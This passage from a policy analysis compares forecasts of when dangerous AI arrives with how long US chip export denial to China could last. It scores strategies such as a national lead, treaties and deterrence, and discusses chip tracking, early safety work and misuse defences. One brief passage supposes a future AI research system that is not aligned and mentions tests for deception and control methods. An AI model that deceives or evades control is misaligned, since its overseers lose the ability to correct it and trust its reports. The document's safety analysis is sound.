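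The definition of dangerous AI also depends on the strategy. For alignment and deterrence, it is a system that can do AI research by itself. For preventing misuse, it may be a system with a single skill, such as turning software flaws into working attacks, which some models could already do in 2026.

### When dangerous AI might arrive

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at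 virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the group's forecasts with two others. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2027 but doesn't define it, so Lee asks how anyone will score the prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, defines AGI as systems that outperform the top tenth of experts in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

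| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | "Transformative" AI | By 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
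| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60 percent chance by January 2030, 80 percent by January 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AGI as defined above | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The definitions explain only part of the spread. An Automated Coder is a much less demanding standard than the institute's AGI, but Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding, and the two groups still differ by more than two decades.

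The short forecasts rely on extrapolating how much AI already speeds up AI research. In its August update, the AI Futures Project described a simple version. If programmers with AI work *u* times as fast as they would without it, and the gain *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, then the time until they work 20 times as fast is

months = *d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo put *u* at 2 and *d* at 5, which gives 21 months, or spring 2028. If the gain doubled every ten months instead, the same formula would give early 2030. The doubling time comes mainly from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed, and the group admits that the employees probably overestimate it.

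Better evidence came on 5 November, when METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR did not rule out a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Even in their most aggressive model, Lifland and colleagues had estimated less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. They then tried several extrapolations, which gave arrival dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028.

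Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caveats. The index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

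The long forecast also has weaknesses. The institute's survey closed on 11 May, half a year before METR's report. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. These results give good reason to distrust 2050 as a central estimate, though an 18-month record is weak evidence of whether a trend will hold for ten years.

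Forecasts of short timelines also change a great deal. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months before April 2026. In August he gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues all expected it in 2027. A policy that makes sense only if one of these dates is right will need rewriting several times before anyone knows whether the date was right.

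### Three arrival dates against three end dates

It is therefore more useful to test the strategies against several dates for the arrival of dangerous AI and the end of denial. Arrival in 2028 is close to what Anthropic and the AI Futures Project expect, 2032 allows for several years of delay, and 2045 is near the institute's median. Denial could end in 2028 if Washington resumed sales of advanced chips, or in 2031 if China reached Nvidia's 2026 output in the year given by the central estimate. It could last until 2036 only if suppliers kept cooperating until China was beginning to make EUV machines in volume. The next table shows how many years of denial would remain after dangerous AI arrived, with a minus sign where denial ended first.

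| Denial ends | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2032 | Arrival in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | −4 | −17 |
| 2031 | 3 | −1 | −14 |
| 2036 | 8 | 4 | −9 |

In the results below, a strategy "passes" if denial lasts long enough, but it may still fail for other reasons. The table's results for the two treaty strategies are based on the assumptions that serious negotiations begin when dangerous AI arrives and that inspections take about two years to replace denial.

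| Strategy | Denial it needs after arrival | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2032 | Arrival in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National lead | A few months to 3 years | Weakened if denial ends in 2028; passes if 2031 or 2036 | Fails if 2028 or 2031; passes if 2036 | Fails |
| Halt | About 2 years, then a treaty for perhaps decades | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Slowdown | About 2 years, then a treaty for about 10 | Weakened if 2028; passes if 2031 or 2036 | Weakened if 2028 or 2031; passes if 2036 | Weakened |
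| Deterrence | None | Does not depend on denial | Does not depend on denial | Does not depend on denial |
| Nonproliferation, if permanent | Unlimited | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Relying on a national lead is the strategy most sensitive to when denial ends relative to the arrival of dangerous AI. Suppose the leader has ten times its rival's compute, chip stocks grow 3.3-fold a year, and algorithms improve threefold a year. If denial continues, the rival takes 12 months to reach where the leader was on the day dangerous AI arrived. If the rival can buy as many new chips as the leader from that day, it takes about four and a half months. That is within the two to nine months of Greenblatt's Plan C, and delivering and installing the chips would add some time. But if sales resume a year before dangerous AI arrives, the lead is under two months and the strategy fails.

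The treaty strategies lose leverage if denial ends early, because China would have less to gain from an enforced tie. It might still sign out of fear of losing control of AI, so these entries are marked "weakened" rather than "fails". Once China has signed and admitted inspectors, *S* no longer matters. A halt is weakened even if denial lasts until the inspections work, because better algorithms still make its compute limits less effective.

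Deterrence lasts as long as each side's projects stay open to sabotage, and ending chip denial would not shorten that time much.

Permanent nonproliferation fails in every column for the same reason. A temporary version can work with a few months, but it would have less time if denial to China ended and Chinese open-weight models followed the frontier more closely.

### The dispute over short and long timelines

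The table shows why people who agree about the facts of chipmaking disagree about export controls. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes a disagreement between Dario Amodei, who expected extremely capable AI by 2026 or 2027, and Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. If transformative AI is two or three years away, strict controls can deny China the chips to use it at scale. If it is ten years away or more, China will have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls will have cost American companies revenue and helped China become independent sooner.

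The centre also warns that every chip China makes at home reduces its dependence on Taiwan, while the United States stays dependent. A war over Taiwan would then hurt the American economy more than the Chinese one, and Chinese leaders might become more willing to risk it. The commercial costs of the controls have so far been smaller than companies feared. Equipment suppliers warned of a "death spiral" when the controls began, but they did very well in the first two years.

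Jensen Huang argued for selling chips to China in April 2026, when he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, which leaves China open to American pressure later. But Beijing understands this too, and Washington can't keep that leverage by selling chips that China won't accept.

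The two sides could agree on more if they separated chips from chipmaking machines. A chip ban affects Chinese models within a year or two, but a new machine ban does so only after Chinese stockpiles run out. If dangerous AI arrives in 2028, the only controls that matter are chip denial, memory denial, limits on rented compute and perhaps an end to machine servicing. If it arrives in 2032, machine controls matter a great deal. If it arrives in 2045, neither chip nor machine controls imposed in 2026 are likely to matter much.

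Supporters of strict controls argue that even leaky, temporary controls widen a lead. Suppose the United States sold China half as many chips as it bought for itself, the cap in the H200 rule, for one year before dangerous AI arrived and then kept selling at that rate. In the example above, the lead would be about four and a half months, compared with under two if China could buy as much as the leader. The leaks also show how much the chips are worth to Chinese developers. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. When Washington restricted rented compute in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

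CSIS goes further and argues that the controls will work better with time, because China's mix of chip sources won't be enough once one leading model takes millions of chips. This is the opposite of Thompson's argument. As a rough check using the earlier estimates, if Huawei's output grew 1.9-fold a year, it would make about 11.5 million H100-equivalents in 2030. A leading site of 2 million chips, each only as fast as the average Nvidia chip of 2026, would have the computing power of about 8 million H100s. Building one such site in China would take about 70 percent of Huawei's production that year, and more if American chips had improved by then. So CSIS is probably right up to about 2030, provided that developers keep needing sites this large.

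None of this helps in the 2045 case. Even if the world's stock of chips grew only 1.5-fold a year, chips bought before denial ended in 2036 would make up less than 3 percent of the stock in 2045.

One way to handle the uncertainty is to give each arrival date a probability, as Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recommends for the power of AI and the difficulty of catching up. Suppose a strategy needs denial to last until one year after dangerous AI arrives, and the coalition has an average remaining life of eight years from the start of 2027, like the convicted cartels. The coalition then has a 69 percent chance of lasting long enough if dangerous AI arrives at the start of 2029, and a 47 percent chance if it arrives at the start of 2032. If it arrives in 2045, the chance is practically zero, because China should have its own machines by then.

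| Belief about arrival | 2029 | 2032 | 2045 | Chance that denial lasts long enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, based on Halstead's odds for an Automated Coder | 60% | 20% | 20% | about 50% |
| Long timelines, invented for comparison | 10% | 20% | 70% | about 16% |

Based on these crude estimates, someone who expects long timelines can reasonably consider denial a poor basis for a safety strategy. Even if timelines are short, denial has only a roughly even chance of lasting long enough.

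On safety grounds alone, the case for strict chip controls over the next few years is stronger than their odds of success suggest. Suppose strict controls bring Chinese substitutes forward by a year, from 2032 to 2031. For safety, this matters only if a strategy needs denial during that year. If dangerous AI arrives in 2028 or 2045, the lost year makes no difference. But if the short forecasts are right, relaxing chip sales too early would remove most of a lead just when it was needed. Strict controls also have economic costs and increase the danger to Taiwan, and a government that thinks dangerous AI is far more likely to arrive in 2045 than in 2028 could reasonably decide that these weigh more.

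### Negotiating while China still needs the chips

If the chokepoint may last only until 2028 or 2031, the United States has to trade it for something more durable before then. The obvious trade is access to compute in return for limits and inspections, which the AI Futures Project wants to settle in one large bargain. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a shared fear of AI doesn't settle who stays ahead. Washington is least likely to concede the things that would attract China, such as published algorithms and time to catch up. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment.

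Friedman reports that the group's members give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk is constant, the agreement would last about 15 years on average, the same as the formal life of START I. Together, the two estimates give a 2 to 8 percent chance that such a treaty is signed and works for a decade. Plan A's supporters can answer that no other plan offers as much time, and that its odds depend partly on how many people work towards it.

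They also argue that a slowdown would cost less than people think. In the scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor. Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, dismiss the danger that the plan is meant to prevent. Trump and Huang rejected even Amodei's milder call to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

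Friedman would begin with narrower steps: the United States and China would notify each other of large projects, let inspectors into declared civilian clusters, test together for specific catastrophic abilities, and conditionally relax some export controls. He also wants concessions that either side can reverse. Renting compute to Chinese companies meets this condition better than selling them chips, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer, while chips sold to China stay there. The American rule of November 2026 already requires licences for large rentals to Chinese companies, so Washington could grant some licences in exchange for inspections.

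Rentals would shorten the US lead. If they doubled China's compute, the lead would shrink by about three and a half months at the growth rates used above, however long it was before. Washington could recover most of that time by ending the rentals, but Chinese developers would keep what they had learned and the models they had trained. Chinese companies would press for the arrangement, since they rented abroad on a large scale until November, but Beijing might refuse to depend on data centres that another government can close.

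Small steps have a different weakness. They take years and do not delay AI by themselves. If the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the only agreements in place may be a hotline and inspections of one cluster. Washington has also used chip sales as leverage in talks about tariffs and minerals, and a concession made in exchange for rare earths cannot be traded again for inspections.

### Inspections that outlast the chokepoint

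Control over supply also lets governments build inspection into the chips themselves, as the Chip Security Act's tracking requirement would. A chipmaker can add tracking to new chips far more easily than anyone can add it to those already installed, and because the stock grows so quickly, new chips soon dominate. If all new chips carried tracking and the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the tracked share after *t* years would be

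1 − 1/3.3ᵗ,

or 91 percent after two years and 97 percent after three. Plan A requires governments to account for about 99 percent of the world's AI compute. New chips alone would reach that after 3.9 years, so a programme that started in January 2028 would get there in late 2031.

Chinese chips are the exception. Huawei's output in 2026 was nearly 4 percent of Nvidia's, so a scheme that tracked only Western chips could not reach 99 percent coverage even now, and the untracked share will grow as Chinese production does. If China joins sooner, inspectors will have fewer untracked chips to find later.

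The work falls first on chip companies, which have to design the tracking and persuade foreign customers to accept it. Nvidia and others object that the technology is untested, which is a fair objection. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project's own review found that essential work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring had not started or was behind schedule. If that work starts only after a crisis, the two years the table allows for inspections is too short.

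Friedman's deeper criticism of verification is that inspectors can tell a government that its rival has broken an agreement, but they can't give either government a reason to stay in it once the balance of power has changed. Both sides also still have to trust the initial declarations of chip numbers, the inspectors, and whoever rules on disputes. He nevertheless calls verification research a sensible investment. It helps several strategies, since a country that relies on deterrence also needs to know what its rivals are doing, and it remains useful if the suppliers stop cooperating with each other.

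### Safety work before the lead begins

A lead has to be long because the leader does its alignment work after dangerous AI arrives, so finishing part of that work beforehand reduces the denial it needs. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 12-month lead requires ten times the rival's compute, while a six-month lead requires only 3.2 times. A programme that did six of its 12 months of alignment work beforehand could therefore manage with the 3.5-fold advantage that Parrack thinks a leading American laboratory already has.

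That early work should include security. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. They also think companies are not on track to align such a system.

Companies that do safety work early give up progress while they are still competing. If Anthropic's models really improve twice as fast as before, the company loses twice as much progress for each month its researchers and chips spend on safety. Government funding, or a rule that reserves a share of every large developer's compute for safety, would spread the burden among American competitors but not Chinese ones.

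Critics doubt that work on today's models will carry over to much stronger ones, and they are partly right. Better security, tests for deception, control methods and staff training can be done early, but the dangerous system itself can't be checked until it exists. AI also may not speed up alignment research as much as it has sped up capabilities. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, whereas judging whether a system has the right aims is neither well specified nor easy to check.

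Scheduling work before *A* requires some idea of when *A* will be, and companies know more about this than governments do. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's redactions to METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. That is a fair objection to publishing them, but a much weaker one to showing them to a government office that can keep secrets, which could warn the people responsible for safety, treaties and defence at the same time.

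Warnings can also be wrong. Ryan Greenblatt follows the subject as closely as almost anyone outside the companies, yet according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he had expected AI to speed up research only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026.

### Defences against misuse

Defenders can't count on a long delay, so they need to start early. If a dangerous skill spreads six months after it first appears and a hospital system takes three years to replace its old equipment, the replacement has to begin two and a half years before the skill appears. For hacking, that date has already passed, so hospitals and utilities would have to rely on cheaper measures during the replacement, such as keeping backups they can restore quickly and disconnecting the oldest machines.

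Chatham House recommends limiting how much compute anyone can use to train powerful models, which questions a hosted model will answer and at what scale, and who may use frontier systems through the cloud. Evading all three limits is harder than evading one. Because they apply to customers rather than to a country, they could stay in place after the United States resumed selling chips to China. The November rule already requires large data centres that want Nvidia chips to certify that they do not serve Chinese customers, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*. Governments could ask for similar certification about criminal or sanctioned customers.

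Such checks take up cloud companies' time and reduce honest customers' privacy somewhat. They also don't stop a gang from running downloaded models on its own chips, though a gang with only a few chips would still have to rent more for a large campaign. The checks are only as effective as those in the least careful country that hosts big data centres. For this reason, Chatham House wants allied governments to adopt them together. It also warns other countries against depending on American and Chinese cloud companies, whose governments may change their minds.

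Biological defences depend least on how long denial lasts, because DNA screening and stocks of protective equipment work just as well if the chip coalition breaks up in 2028 as if it lasts until 2036. They mainly require public money, and much of that spending would be worthwhile against natural epidemics even if dangerous AI did not arrive until 2045.
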